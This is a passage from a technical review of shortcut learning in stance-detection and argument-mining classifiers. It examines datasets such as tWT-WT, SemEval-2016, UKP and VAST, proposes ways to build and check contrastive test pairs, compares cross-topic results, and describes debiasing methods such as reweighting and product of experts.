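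| Test merger | Macro F1: text only | Macro F1: both | Accuracy: text only | Accuracy: both | Accuracy: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS–Aetna | 0.161 | 0.460 | 34% | 49% | 41% |
| Cigna–Express Scripts | 0.258 | 0.386 | 44% | 57% | 66% |
| Anthem–Cigna | 0.297 | 0.596 | 52% | 70% | 57% |
| Aetna–Humana | 0.340 | 0.598 | 51% | 62% | 55% |
| Healthcare average | 0.264 | 0.510 | 45% | 59% | 54% |
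| Disney–Fox | 0.163 | 0.365 | 43% | 44% | 51% |

Without the target, BERT falls to 0.264 on the healthcare mergers, close to the 0.222 for random guessing. On the original WT–WT, BERT had scored the same with and without the target. (The headings of the two average columns in the paper's results table appear to be swapped. The plain means of the per-merger scores are 0.264 and 0.510, and the weighted averages are 0.260 and 0.527.) The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the target, because the version of BERT pretrained on tweets was unstable when given the target, and Kaushal and colleagues replaced it with ordinary BERT.

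The full classifier looks weaker when measured by accuracy. It beats the constant guess by only five points on average and scores below it on Cigna–Express Scripts and Disney–Fox.

### Why the text-only score fell so far

The one-in-three limit applies to only part of tWT–WT. A tweet that originally supported or refuted a merger now appears with three different labels. An originally unrelated tweet is labeled "unrelated" in every copy, so a text-only classifier can label them all correctly. Going by the label ratio, such a classifier can reach at most about 60% accuracy on the whole dataset.

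Even that ceiling doesn't apply to the published test, because the data is split by target. Copies of the same tweet can therefore appear in both the training and test sets. If the Aetna–Humana merger is held out for testing, a tweet supporting it appears in the test set as "support" and, with the negated target, as "refute". The "unrelated" copy has another merger as its target, so it will usually be in the training data. A text-only classifier thus learns to label tweets about Aetna and Humana "unrelated", but the same tweets have other labels in the test set. Conversely, tweets labeled "support" or "comment" in training reappear in the test set as "unrelated".

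This probably explains why the text-only classifier scored below random guessing on CVS–Aetna (0.161 against 0.233). Kaushal and colleagues describe no step that keeps a tweet's copies together. The low scores therefore come partly from misleading training examples, not only from a lack of usable wording. A cleaner test would assign tweets to training or testing before creating the copies.

### Shortcuts that the construction leaves or adds

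A swapped pair is easy to recognise by matching names. If the tweet is about Anthem and Cigna and the target is CVS–Aetna, no company name matches, so the label is "unrelated" regardless of the rest of the tweet. About three in five of the "unrelated" pairs come from swapping. A classifier that identified every unrelated pair and labelled everything else "comment" would have an F1 of 1 for unrelated, 0.75 for comment and 0 for the other two labels, giving a macro F1 of 0.44. The full BERT classifier scored 0.51. Kaushal and colleagues don't report scores for each label, so it's unclear how much of its lead over the text-only classifier comes from distinguishing support from refute.

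Aetna and Cigna are each part of two of the mergers. When a tweet about Aetna and Humana is paired with the target CVS–Aetna, one name matches, so a classifier has to check both companies. Swaps like this test more than a swap between a health insurer and a film studio.

A classifier can still use the old word cues by keeping the rule that "blocked" means refute and reversing its answer when the target is negated. It needs both the tweet and the target to do this, but it doesn't need to understand which merger was blocked. Combined with name matching, the rule would handle most of tWT–WT. It would still fail on a tweet that expresses optimism about one merger and pessimism about another, and the three steps create no new tweets of that kind.

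Negation also doesn't remove target leakage. The CVS–Aetna merger target has almost five times as many support labels as refute labels, and its negated version has the reverse. A rule that ignores the tweet and answers "support" for the original target and "refute" for the negated target is right on 83% of these pairs. Negation makes the support and refute labels equal in number overall, but they remain as uneven as before for each target.

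The twins' names are also artificial. They appear in the data as codes such as NEG_CVS_AET, and the dataset's project page, *What is Targeted-WTWT?*, lets users choose their own sentence for each target. "CVS will not buy Aetna" and "NOT CVS–Aetna" may differ considerably in difficulty, so two published scores on tWT–WT may not be comparable unless the papers give the wording.

### A mirrored test of argument comprehension

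Researchers in argument mining have already reversed labels by negating one input. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a test in which each item has a claim, a reason and two opposite assumptions, called warrants. The classifier has to pick the warrant under which the reason supports the claim. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below the average for untrained people.

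When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two warrants, without the argument, its best run still reached 71% accuracy. The word "not" was one of the main cues. It appears in only one warrant in 64% of the items, and choosing the warrant that contains it is right in 61% of those items.

They then added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. One of their examples, slightly reworded, is about Google:

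| | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google does not hold a harmful monopoly | Google holds a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | (the same) |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |

Each pair of warrants now occurs twice with opposite answers, so any rule that looks only at the warrants gets exactly half right. BERT, trained on items that had not been mirrored this way, averaged 50% over 20 runs, with a best run of 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes this classifier, but the experiment doesn't show what BERT would learn from data without the cue.

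They also trained on mirrored data, and the score rose above chance. They attributed this to new statistical patterns across claims and warrants, not to comprehension. The Google item suggests how such a pattern could arise. In the original, both the claim and the correct warrant contain "not", and in the mirrored copy neither does. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the other warrant when it doesn't, gets both items right. Balancing the warrants removed the cue within them but left a cue in how they match the claims.

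Training on constructed examples requires care. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) keeps its edited test items out of the training data because they could give a model more artificially simple rules to learn. Kaushal and colleagues used the same construction for training and testing in tWT–WT, so any regularity it introduced appears in both.

### Six challenge sets from SemEval-2016

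Yuan, Zhao and Qin, whose work on debiasing came up earlier, helped build a set of challenge tests from the SemEval-2016 data. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SSR*, trained BERT on the original 2,914 training tweets and tested it on six sets that it had not been trained for. Three are subsets of the normal test tweets, one has a new target, and two pair the old tweets with changed targets. The scores are favour-and-against averages over five random seeds, at least according to the paper:

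| Test set | How they made it | Pairs | Text only | Text and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | Unchanged | 1,249 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Text-only failures | Tweets that three text-only BERT runs all got wrong | 319 | 73.9 | 85.6 |
| Rare words | Tweets without the 200 words or phrases of highest PMI for each stance | 403 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Opinion aimed elsewhere | Tweets that mention the target only indirectly or not at all | 425 | 38.2 | 42.6 |
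| Donald Trump | Tweets on a target absent from training | 707 | 11.4 | 28.1 |
| Replaced targets | Original tweets with another target, all labelled "none" | 3,978 | 32.0 | 47.1 |
| Negated targets | Original tweets with a negated target and the label reversed | 1,249 | 17.6 | 17.4 |

The two classifiers are 1.4 points apart on the original test set, but 17 apart on Trump and 15 on replaced targets. So BERT had learned to use the target to some extent, but this hardly improved its score on the original test set. Still, 28.1 is a poor score. Yuan and colleagues give no majority-class baseline for Trump, but if 40% of the tweets were against him, always answering "against" would score 28.6.

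Both classifiers score about 17 points lower on the rare-word set, where their scores are almost equal. We would expect this if the full classifier relied on the same words as the text-only one. But the filter also removes tweets whose frequent stance words are good evidence, and it may change the mix of labels. Without the score of a baseline that always guesses the same label on these 403 tweets, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to shortcuts.

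When the target is negated, a text-only classifier gives the same answer as before, so every favour or against answer that was right becomes wrong. The full classifier scored the same as the text-only one, which suggests that it mostly ignored the added "not". Nothing in training discouraged this, because no target in the training data had an opposite. In their later paper, Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding negated examples to the training data would help, but doubt that this would amount to robust reasoning about stance.

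Negation is itself also a difficulty. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reviews research in which language models often fail on negated statements in comprehension tests unrelated to stance. It also points out that a negated statement can be a contrary of the original, meaning that both can be false. The SemEval set has a similar case, where the opposite for "atheism" is "theism" and an agnostic might reject both. For people and movements, Yuan and colleagues put "NOT" in front of the name, and it's not obvious what favouring "NOT Hillary Clinton" would mean beyond opposing her.

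### Problems with the replaced and filtered sets

The correct answer for every pair in the replaced-target set is "none", so a classifier that always gives this answer gets every pair right. The set is useful only alongside another on which that answer fails. The published score of 47.1 also can't be the average F1 for favour and against, because no pair has either label and the F1 for each is zero or undefined. Yuan and colleagues must have used another measure here, perhaps accuracy.

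Some of its labels may also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues kept a replacement target if a search for it and related terms from a knowledge base found no mention in the tweet. But SemEval's annotators were supposed to infer stance even towards targets that a tweet never names, such as a stance on Donald Trump from praise for Jeb Bush. A tweet against abortion may well suggest a stance on the feminist movement. Labelling such pairs "none" contradicts the definition of stance that the classifier was trained on and penalises it for a reasonable inference.

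The text-only failures have a different problem. Three text-only runs all got these 319 tweets wrong, yet a text-only run with a new seed scored 73.9 on them, higher than on the full test set. Yuan and colleagues conclude that one run's failures may not carry over to the next, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They report an accuracy of 70.1% for text-only BERT, or about 373 errors per run. If three runs share 319 errors, a fourth should miss most of the same tweets. A mistake in selecting or scoring the tweets seems at least as likely.

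A builder who selects items by a model's failures should retrain the model with a few new random seeds and test it on those items before release. If the new runs do well, the set has captured noise or an error in the pipeline and doesn't do what its name suggests. It's safer to select by a property of the text, such as whether people need to know the target to label it.

### Crossing two texts with two targets

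The most complete design balances the labels across both inputs. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, did this for fact checking, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. On the dataset they studied, BERT classified 61.7% of examples correctly from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

"Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models" (Schuster et al., 2019) describes a test set built from 239 pairs of claim and evidence in the FEVER dataset. For each original pair, it adds a second with the same label but a contrary fact. If the original claim and evidence both say that Tim Roth is English, the new ones both say that he is American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence turns every original pair into four, for a total of 956. Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each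 label, so neither predicts the label alone. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary FEVER data to 58.3% on this set. Two people who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so the pairs are not unreasonably hard.

This is the same arrangement as the table of two merger tweets and two mergers, which needs an exclusive-or rule. People building stance datasets can use it directly, although it takes much more work than swapping or negating targets because someone has to write the second text. It also doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the Tim Roth example, checking whether "English" or "American" occurs in both halves gives the right answer in all four cells.

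### Writing and checking new pairs

The following procedure combines the parts of these designs that worked with checks for the problems they ran into.

1. Start from texts that need the target. Two people label each text without seeing the target, as in Li and Scarton's rumour study, and the builder keeps the texts that they can't label. Texts that discuss two targets are the best candidates. Kim and colleagues list a few datasets with human labels for more than one target, including one on Trump and Clinton, but note that such data are scarce and mostly in English. Rival candidates are also a weak choice, since opposing one often means supporting the other.
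2. Choose a second target that shares vocabulary with the first. A tweet about Aetna and Humana paired with CVS–Aetna is a better test than the same tweet paired with Disney–Fox.
3. Where the label has to be reversed, use an opposite that people would recognise, such as "pro-life movement" for "legalization of abortion". If some targets contain "not", make sure that they are equally common under every label.
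4. Write a second text that reverses the labels of both targets, so that each group has two texts, two targets and four pairs. Change more than one word, and vary where the names occur.
5. Have at least two people label every pair without seeing the intended label. They should be able to mark a pair as ambiguous, as in the user study for *Truth or Twist?* (2025), where annotators could say that a text fits several labels. Drop pairs on which they disagree with the intended label.
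6. Assign whole groups to training or testing. If the pairs are for testing only, keep all of them out of the training data.
7. Train text-only and target-only classifiers on part of the new pairs and test them on the rest. Then try simple rules that use both inputs, such as name matching, word overlap, and whether both halves contain a negation. If any of these beats guessing by a clear margin, rewrite the pairs responsible.
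8. Score whole groups as well as single pairs. With two labels, random guessing gets all four pairs of a group right one time in sixteen, and a text-only classifier never does.

Language models make the fourth step much cheaper but the seventh more important. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak had three models rewrite part of an inference dataset using the instructions given to crowd workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis were 86% to 96% accurate on the generated data, far higher than on the human-written data. A simple classifier using just ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each generated set. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in hypotheses that contradicted the premise.

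Checking the labels would not have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for the human-written data. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may repeat themselves less, but a builder can find out only by running the one-input tests on the generated pairs. Some of the repetition seems to come from the prompt, because the models reused words from its examples. Varying the examples between requests is an easy precaution.

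When a model rewords a target, the correct stance label can reverse. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) describes a case in which the correct target was "permit to carry gun" and GPT-4o proposed "gun control". A similarity score would probably accept the replacement because the two are closely related, but the stance towards one is the reverse of the stance towards the other. Someone should therefore label the text again whenever a model rewords its target.

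## Testing on targets and datasets not seen in training

A test can expose a shortcut only if the correlation behind it differs between the training and test data. Researchers can change the correlation deliberately by writing pairs of examples. It takes less work to split existing data so that the test texts have different targets or come from a different source, but how much this reveals depends on how much the test texts differ from the training texts.

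### What each kind of split removes

| Test data | Shortcuts that stop working | Shortcuts that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the same dataset | None | All of them |
| One target held out, with related targets in training | The most common label for each target | Words shared by related targets, sentiment, habits of the dataset's builders |
| Distant targets held out | Also most words tied to a subject | Sentiment, habits of the dataset's builders |
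| Another dataset | Also most habits of one dataset's builders | Cues common to both datasets, often including sentiment |

Holding out a target doesn't remove all target leakage. If most people oppose most of the targets in a dataset, a classifier that always answers "against" will usually be right on a held-out target too. Mismatched neutral pairs like those in VAST also appear in both training and test data however the dataset is split, because the builders made them the same way for every topic.

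A classifier that relies on subject words can still do well on an unseen target if that target is related to those in its training data. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that cross-topic classifiers generalise only between closely related topics, and that their classifier restricted mostly to closed-class words did better on distant topics.

Testing on another dataset is the hardest test, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. A new dataset often changes both the topics and the kind of text, and usually the definition of the labels as well. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (2023) treats new topics, new kinds of text and new languages as separate problems.

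### Leaks between training and test data

Holding out a target is a weak test if nearly the same texts appear in both the training and test data. *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection* (Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens, 2024) discusses an example from same-side classification, where a classifier decides whether two arguments on one topic take the same side. The best F1 was 0.737 on a version of the data with more overlap between training and test texts, but at most 0.624 when other researchers later separated the texts carefully. The two results come from different models, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

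Allaway and McKeown assigned each comment in VAST to only one of the training, development and test sets, so that no comment appeared in more than one. To find reworded topics, they counted two topics as a close match if the cosine similarity between their word vectors was at least 0.9. This check would probably not match "anti second amendment" with "gun control", since the two phrases share no words, so someone who knows the debates should also read through the list of targets.

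Choosing training settings can leak information too. If the development data have the same targets as the training data, the builder will favour settings that suit those targets. One team in a competition on Arabic tweets found that validating on the training targets substantially overestimated performance on a new target (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026, *StanceEval 2026*). The team got more reliable estimates by holding out a training target for validation.

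### The gap between seen and unseen topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, compared random and cross-topic splits of the UKP corpus. They trained five models on each, using three different divisions of the data and three random seeds. These are the macro F1 scores, out of 100:

| Model | Topics seen in training | Unseen topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 55.4 | 51.4 | 4.0 |
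| BART | 69.8 | 61.9 | 7.9 |
| BERT | 67.2 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa | 68.9 | 55.5 | 13.4 |
| DeBERTa | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.2 |
| Average | 66.3 | 56.3 | 10.0 |

DeBERTa was the best model on seen topics, just ahead of BART, but scored six points lower than BART on unseen ones. Someone who chose between them using a random split would have picked the weaker model for new topics.

Waldis and colleagues also froze eight models and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The average gap was 11.0 points for stance and 0.5 for identifying parts of speech. The models could therefore process grammar on unfamiliar topics about as well as on familiar ones, and the difficulty lay mostly in the stance task.

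Larger models did better mainly on seen topics. With the same linear method, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 66.8 on seen topics and 44.2 on unseen ones, while ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, scored 54.8 and 45.9. Removing duplicates from the pretraining text seemed to help on unseen topics, where the 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 41.6 and a version trained on deduplicated text scored 50.4, above ALBERT. But these are old models with a simple classifier attached, so the results are weak evidence about how current models behave when prompted.

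Part of the gap probably comes from topic words. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) gradually added sentences from the test topic to the training data, which raised the classifiers' recall but lowered their precision. The paper concludes that models emphasise topic-related information over more general features once they have examples from the topic.

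### Why some topics are harder than others

The average over held-out topics hides large differences between topics. Reuver and colleagues held out each UKP topic in turn and tested BERT on it, using ten random seeds per topic. They also tested a support vector machine that uses only bag-of-words features in this way, but without repeated seeds.

| Held-out topic | Bag of words | BERT | Difference |
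|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.015 |
| Abortion | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.070 |
| Death penalty | 0.482 | 0.562 | 0.080 |
| Marijuana legalization | 0.323 | 0.607 | 0.284 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.598 | 0.660 | 0.062 |
| Minimum wage | 0.615 | 0.670 | 0.055 |
| School uniforms | 0.576 | 0.678 | 0.102 |
| Cloning | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.108 |
| Average | 0.520 | 0.617 | 0.097 |

On seven of the eight topics, the bag-of-words model scored within 0.11 of BERT. Reuver and colleagues attribute BERT's large average lead to the marijuana topic. This somewhat overstates that topic's effect, since BERT still leads by an average of 0.070 on the other seven. The differences given here come from subtracting the scores, and the paper prints slightly different ones for gun control and nuclear energy.

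Even these scores overstate BERT's ability to recognise stance, because they include the "no argument" class, on which it consistently scored about 0.80. Its average F1 for pro and con alone was about 0.40 on gun control, compared with 0.64 on cloning.

On abortion, BERT labelled 33% of the pro arguments correctly, 44% as "con" and 23% as "no argument". Among the pro arguments it recognised as arguments, it got the side right 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. On minimum wage, it correctly labelled 60% of both pro and con arguments. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. Holding out abortion removes fewer con examples from the training data than holding out cloning, nuclear energy or the death penalty, yet BERT's con score was lowest on abortion.

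One likely cause is that the same argument supports opposite labels in different debates:

| Topic as named in the dataset | Side that "innocent people will die" usually supports |
|---|---|
| Gun control | pro |
| Abortion | con |
| Death penalty | con |

With gun control held out, a classifier learns from the other two debates to associate innocent deaths with "con". In most runs, BERT gave the label "con" to a sentence saying that high-capacity magazines raised the death rate in mass shootings, although the sentence supports gun control. This association can't be the only cause of errors. With the death penalty held out, the abortion debate still links deaths to "con", but in most runs BERT labelled a sentence about innocent people freed from death row as "pro".

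The conflict also depends on how the dataset's builders named the topics. If they had used "gun ownership" instead of "gun control", the argument about innocent deaths would be "con" in all three debates, and a crude rule linking deaths to "con" would work on each. Proposals to ban something cause a similar problem, because criticism of the thing supports the proposal. In *Multilingual Argument Mining* (2020), a zero-shot baseline scored poorly on seven topics in languages other than English, and five of the seven proposed a ban. A cross-topic test should therefore include targets named from both sides, such as "gun control" and "gun rights".

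BERT also lacked knowledge of particular debates, and often failed to connect a defence of the Second Amendment with opposition to gun control. A bag-of-words classifier trained only on abortion scored 0.595 on that topic, higher than the 0.533 that BERT scored when trained without abortion examples. The abortion classifier's most useful words, such as "babies" and "conception", did not overlap with the top words of a classifier trained on all eight topics. A classifier tested on an unseen topic therefore loses some legitimate knowledge of the debate as well as shortcuts.

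### Whether more training topics help

In a 2024 study, Reuver and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of topics a classifier was trained on and its score. They trained RoBERTa on 100 examples from each of seven datasets separately, with between 3 and 80 training topics. Before running the experiments, they had registered a prediction that the number of topics would make no difference, although training on more topics might seem likely to make a classifier less dependent on any one of them.

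This is only weak evidence against using more topics. The datasets also differed in their texts, labels and test topics, and some classifiers had barely learned the task. On the four cross-topic datasets with two labels, the basic pro/con classifier averaged 0.534, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The highest scores came from the dataset with 80 training topics, but its texts are from debating websites and its topics are formal proposals, which may be easier. A fairer test would vary the number of topics within one large dataset while keeping the number of examples fixed.

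The same study tested the claim that same-side classification transfers better than pro/con classification, on the grounds that comparing two arguments requires less knowledge of the topic. On the two-label cross-topic datasets, same-side classification averaged 0.543, compared with 0.552 for pro/con. It did better when the model was first trained on natural language inference and processed both arguments together, averaging 0.623 compared with 0.541 for pro/con, but its results still varied greatly between datasets.

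### Recent results on unseen targets

Scores on VAST have risen considerably since 2020, when BERT reached a macro F1 of 65.3 out of 100. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on VAST and on ZS-CSD, a dataset of Chinese conversations. The best system in the 2025 paper that introduced ZS-CSD scored 43.8.

| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|
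| GPT-5.6, prompted | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the dataset | 79.9 | 60.9 |

The trained model is slightly ahead on VAST but about 13 points behind GPT-5.6 on ZS-CSD, possibly because the VAST scores mix topics that occur in the training data with topics that don't, while every ZS-CSD test target is new. But Qwen2.5-7B is also a much smaller model, and ZS-CSD requires following a conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unseen targets. ZS-CSD excludes only exact repeats of target names, so some test targets may be close paraphrases of training targets.

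GPT-5.6 scores lower overall on ZS-CSD than on VAST because its neutral F1 falls from 82.1 to 58.7. VAST's randomly paired neutral examples are probably easier to recognise. GPT-5.6 averages 81.1 on favour and against in ZS-CSD and 76.1 in VAST, so it distinguishes the two sides better in the Chinese conversations.

The StanceEval competition allows a direct comparison of a related target with distant ones. In the first track, teams had training tweets about women's empowerment, among other targets, and were tested on women driving. In the second, they trained on COVID-19 vaccines and digital transformation and were tested on electric cars and a three-term school year. The best favour-and-against score was higher in the second track (0.940) than in the first (0.899), although one would expect the second to be harder. Among the baselines, MARBERT, a trained Arabic model, also did better on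 the second track, with 0.722 against 0.645.

Albalawi and colleagues caution that the targets differ in difficulty as well as in distance. Opinion on women driving was evenly split and often sarcastic, whereas 70% of the tweets about the school year were against it. Based on the label counts, always predicting each target's most common label would score about 0.60 on the second track, if the score pools its two targets, but only 0.31 on the first. Teams had no training labels for these targets, but a language model may already have learned which reforms were unpopular.

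The score also doesn't show how badly systems handled tweets with no stance. The winner of the first track averaged 0.899 on favour and against but 0.665 with "none" included, so its F1 for "none" was only about 0.20. The winner of the second track scored about 0.76 on that label.

Some teams also had more information than the term "unseen target" suggests. Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi (2026), in *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026*, found labelled tweets about women driving in another public dataset and added eight of them to each prompt. On held-out tweets from that dataset, randomly chosen examples raised the score from 79.5 to 84.8, and examples similar to the test tweet raised it to 89.0. For the second track, they adjusted their predictions to match the published number of test tweets with each label. Someone classifying tweets on a genuinely new target would have neither the labelled examples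 nor the label counts, though using them may be sensible in a competition.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The largest test across datasets is *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, by Feger, Boland and Dietze. They selected 17 English datasets from the 52 they reviewed, reduced each to argument and non-argument sentences, and sampled 850 of each. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP (a model with extra pretraining on argument components) on each dataset and tested them on all the others. The task was to recognise arguments, not to identify which side they take.

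When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, the best macro F1 averaged 0.79. When they were tested on a different dataset, 97% of scores fell below 0.79, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5, the expected score for random guessing on these balanced samples. These scores are from the best of the four models for each pair of datasets, so a typical model did worse.

However, 0.79 is a demanding standard for some of the datasets. Even models trained on Wikipedia discussion pages scored at most 0.65 on them, so low scores there don't necessarily reflect poor transfer. It is fairer to compare each transfer score with the test dataset's own within-dataset score. Feger and colleagues' second experiment, which trained models on 16 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, allows this comparison. The best model was 0.02 below the within-dataset score on company earnings calls, 0.09 below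 on UKP and 0.25 below on computer-graphics papers. The average drop was 0.12.

One experiment tested which words the models used by removing function words, other very common words, discourse markers and punctuation, which together make up about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". In the tests between pairs of datasets, the average score changed by at most 0.02 for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and fell by 0.05 for WRAP.

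Those small changes are less informative than they seem, because the three standard models averaged only 0.56 to 0.58 to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. The within-dataset results are stronger evidence. On UKP, the best score fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, so a model could identify arguments almost as well without words such as "because" and "therefore". Across all 17 datasets, the best score fell by an average of 0.07.

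Most of the datasets also differ in subject, so classifiers can use content words as a shortcut. But those words can be legitimate evidence too, because "increase", "easily" and "routes" suggest a proposal and its benefit even without the grammar that connects them.

### A dataset labelled by five phrases

AEC, a set of sentences from online debates, is the extreme case. Its labels rely on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A BERT classifier trained on AEC scored 0.96 on it, the highest within-dataset score among the 17 datasets. When Feger and colleagues instead trained the four models on the other 16 datasets, the models scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on AEC.

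Transfer in the other direction was no better. Models trained on AEC scored between 0.36 and 0.56 on the other datasets, where always giving the same answer would score 0.33. When the experimenters removed the markers along with the other function words, the within-dataset score fell from 0.96 to at most 0.59.

The classifier learned its dataset's labels correctly, but a builder who looked only at the 0.96 might wrongly conclude that it recognises arguments almost perfectly. If the presence of "so" or "if" determines the label, relying on those words works on that dataset but is a poor way to find arguments elsewhere.

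### When datasets define the label differently

Performance can also drop between datasets because their annotators were labelling different things. Of the 17 datasets, 11 define arguments by the presence of a claim, while UKP requires evidence or reasoning. Even the datasets based on claims define a claim differently, as a conclusion, a stance or something broader. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) notes that argument datasets also differ in which parts of an argument they label and how they connect those parts, which makes comparisons difficult.

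Feger and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not the only cause. On average, the models correctly identified 74% of non-arguments but only 56% of arguments, and the researchers attribute this gap partly to differing definitions of an argument. But a classifier that relies on familiar subject words could produce the same gap, because it would find fewer of those words in a new dataset and miss more arguments.

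Results on individual datasets suggest that both causes matter. Models trained on UKP scored above 0.75 on medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, even though those datasets define arguments by claims. But a classifier trained on claims in computer-graphics papers scored only 0.45 on claims in student essays, although "claim" may not mean quite the same thing in both.

The most direct way to separate the causes is to relabel some of the test data. People who follow the training dataset's guidelines label a sample from the new dataset, without seeing its original labels, and the builder scores the classifier against both sets of labels. Take these invented results:

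| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training dataset's own test set | 85% |
| New dataset, original labels | 65% |
| Same texts, relabelled under the training guidelines | 77% |

Of the 20-point drop, 12 points disappear when the definition stays the same. The other 8 come from the change in texts and may reflect shortcuts that no longer work, missing knowledge of the subject or harder wording. Thorn Jakobsen later worked on a study that collected labels for the same documents under four guidelines. Such data also show how often two definitions give the same document different labels, which limits the score to expect from even a perfect classifier.

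Two easier comparisons each hold one factor fixed. Testing on a new topic within one dataset keeps the annotation guidelines the same, so the 10-point gap that Waldis and colleagues found on UKP can't come from a change of definition. Testing on a topic that two datasets share, such as abortion in UKP and in TACO, a dataset of tweets, reduces the change in subject but leaves the difference between web articles and tweets.

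Scoring favour and against separately from "none" also helps, because definitions of "none" vary most across datasets. This isn't enough if favour and against also differ in meaning. For example, a classifier trained on attitudes towards politicians could fail on the merger forecasts in WT–WT even if it uses no shortcuts.

### Reporting the worst target

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation should report the score on the worst held-out topic instead of the average, and Reuver and colleagues endorse this. Reporting both is better, along with the score for every target if there are few enough to list. BERT's UKP result would then read "0.617 on average, 0.530 on gun control". A user who wants to classify opinions on a new and contentious issue needs the worst-topic score at least as much as the average.

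The worst score needs some checks before it can count as a failure to generalise:

- **Random seeds.** When Reuver and colleagues trained the larger version of BERT, five of the ten seeds failed on one topic each, giving only the answer "no argument". The failures were on different topics, so they came from unstable training. Without those seeds, the average rose from 0.596 to 0.636.
- **Label quality.** On UKP, agreement between experts and crowd workers was 0.889 on Cohen's kappa for school uniforms but 0.576 for the death penalty. A classifier may score lower on the death penalty partly because people disagree about the correct labels.
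- **Label counts.** Always giving the most common label scores differently on each target, so every target needs its own baseline.
- **Number of texts.** The median topic in VAST has one example, so the worst score on a single topic would nearly always be zero. Grouping topics into broader subjects, such as education or public health, gives a more useful figure.

The uncertainty in the average should also reflect the number of targets. Texts on the same target tend to be easy or hard together, so a thousand tweets about one politician are much less informative about new targets than a thousand tweets about a hundred politicians. Li and colleagues handled this by repeatedly resampling whole targets, with all their texts, and recalculating the difference between two models. ZS-CSD has 2,584 test examples but only 45 targets, and the number of targets limits how confidently anyone can predict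 a model's performance on a new one.

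## Training a classifier to rely less on shortcuts

Debiasing methods differ mainly in what the builder must provide. Some need more balanced data, others need a model of the shortcut or extra labels, and one replaces stance detection with a different task. Researchers developed most of these methods for natural language inference and fact checking, and have tried only some of them on stance data.

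### Balancing the data

The easiest option is to reweight the examples already in the dataset. The developer first trains a deliberately limited classifier, such as one given only the text and not the target. Each example is then weighted by 1 − b, where b is the probability the limited classifier assigns to the correct label. Examples that can be confidently classified using the shortcut alone therefore have little influence when the main classifier is trained.

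Reweighting fails when no examples clearly contradict the shortcut. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) added to an inference dataset a code word that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The limited classifier gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights came out almost equal. On test data with random code words, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the best of their other methods reached 77.9%. WT–WT has a similar gap, because nearly all of its tweets lack a second target and reweighting can't supply one.

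Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples in which the correlation is reversed, such as the negated mergers in tWT–WT. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) automates this for text classifiers in general. One network selects the words that seem to justify a label, the method uses those words to generate counterfactual examples, and a new network trained on the enlarged dataset selects the words for the next round.

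Combining better data with better training can also help. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions, using a dataset in which shared words usually signal a duplicate. They then added 2,500 pairs that share most of their words, most of which are not duplicates. With the new data alone, BERT classified 71.6% of similar held-out pairs correctly. This rose to 77.1% when they also used confidence regularisation, one of the methods described next.

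### Training against a model of the shortcut

Product of experts trains the main classifier as half of a team. The other half is a fixed, already trained model of the shortcut. If p is the main classifier's probabilities and b the shortcut model's, the team's prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

which means multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training penalises the team's errors but changes only the main classifier, which then works alone at test time.

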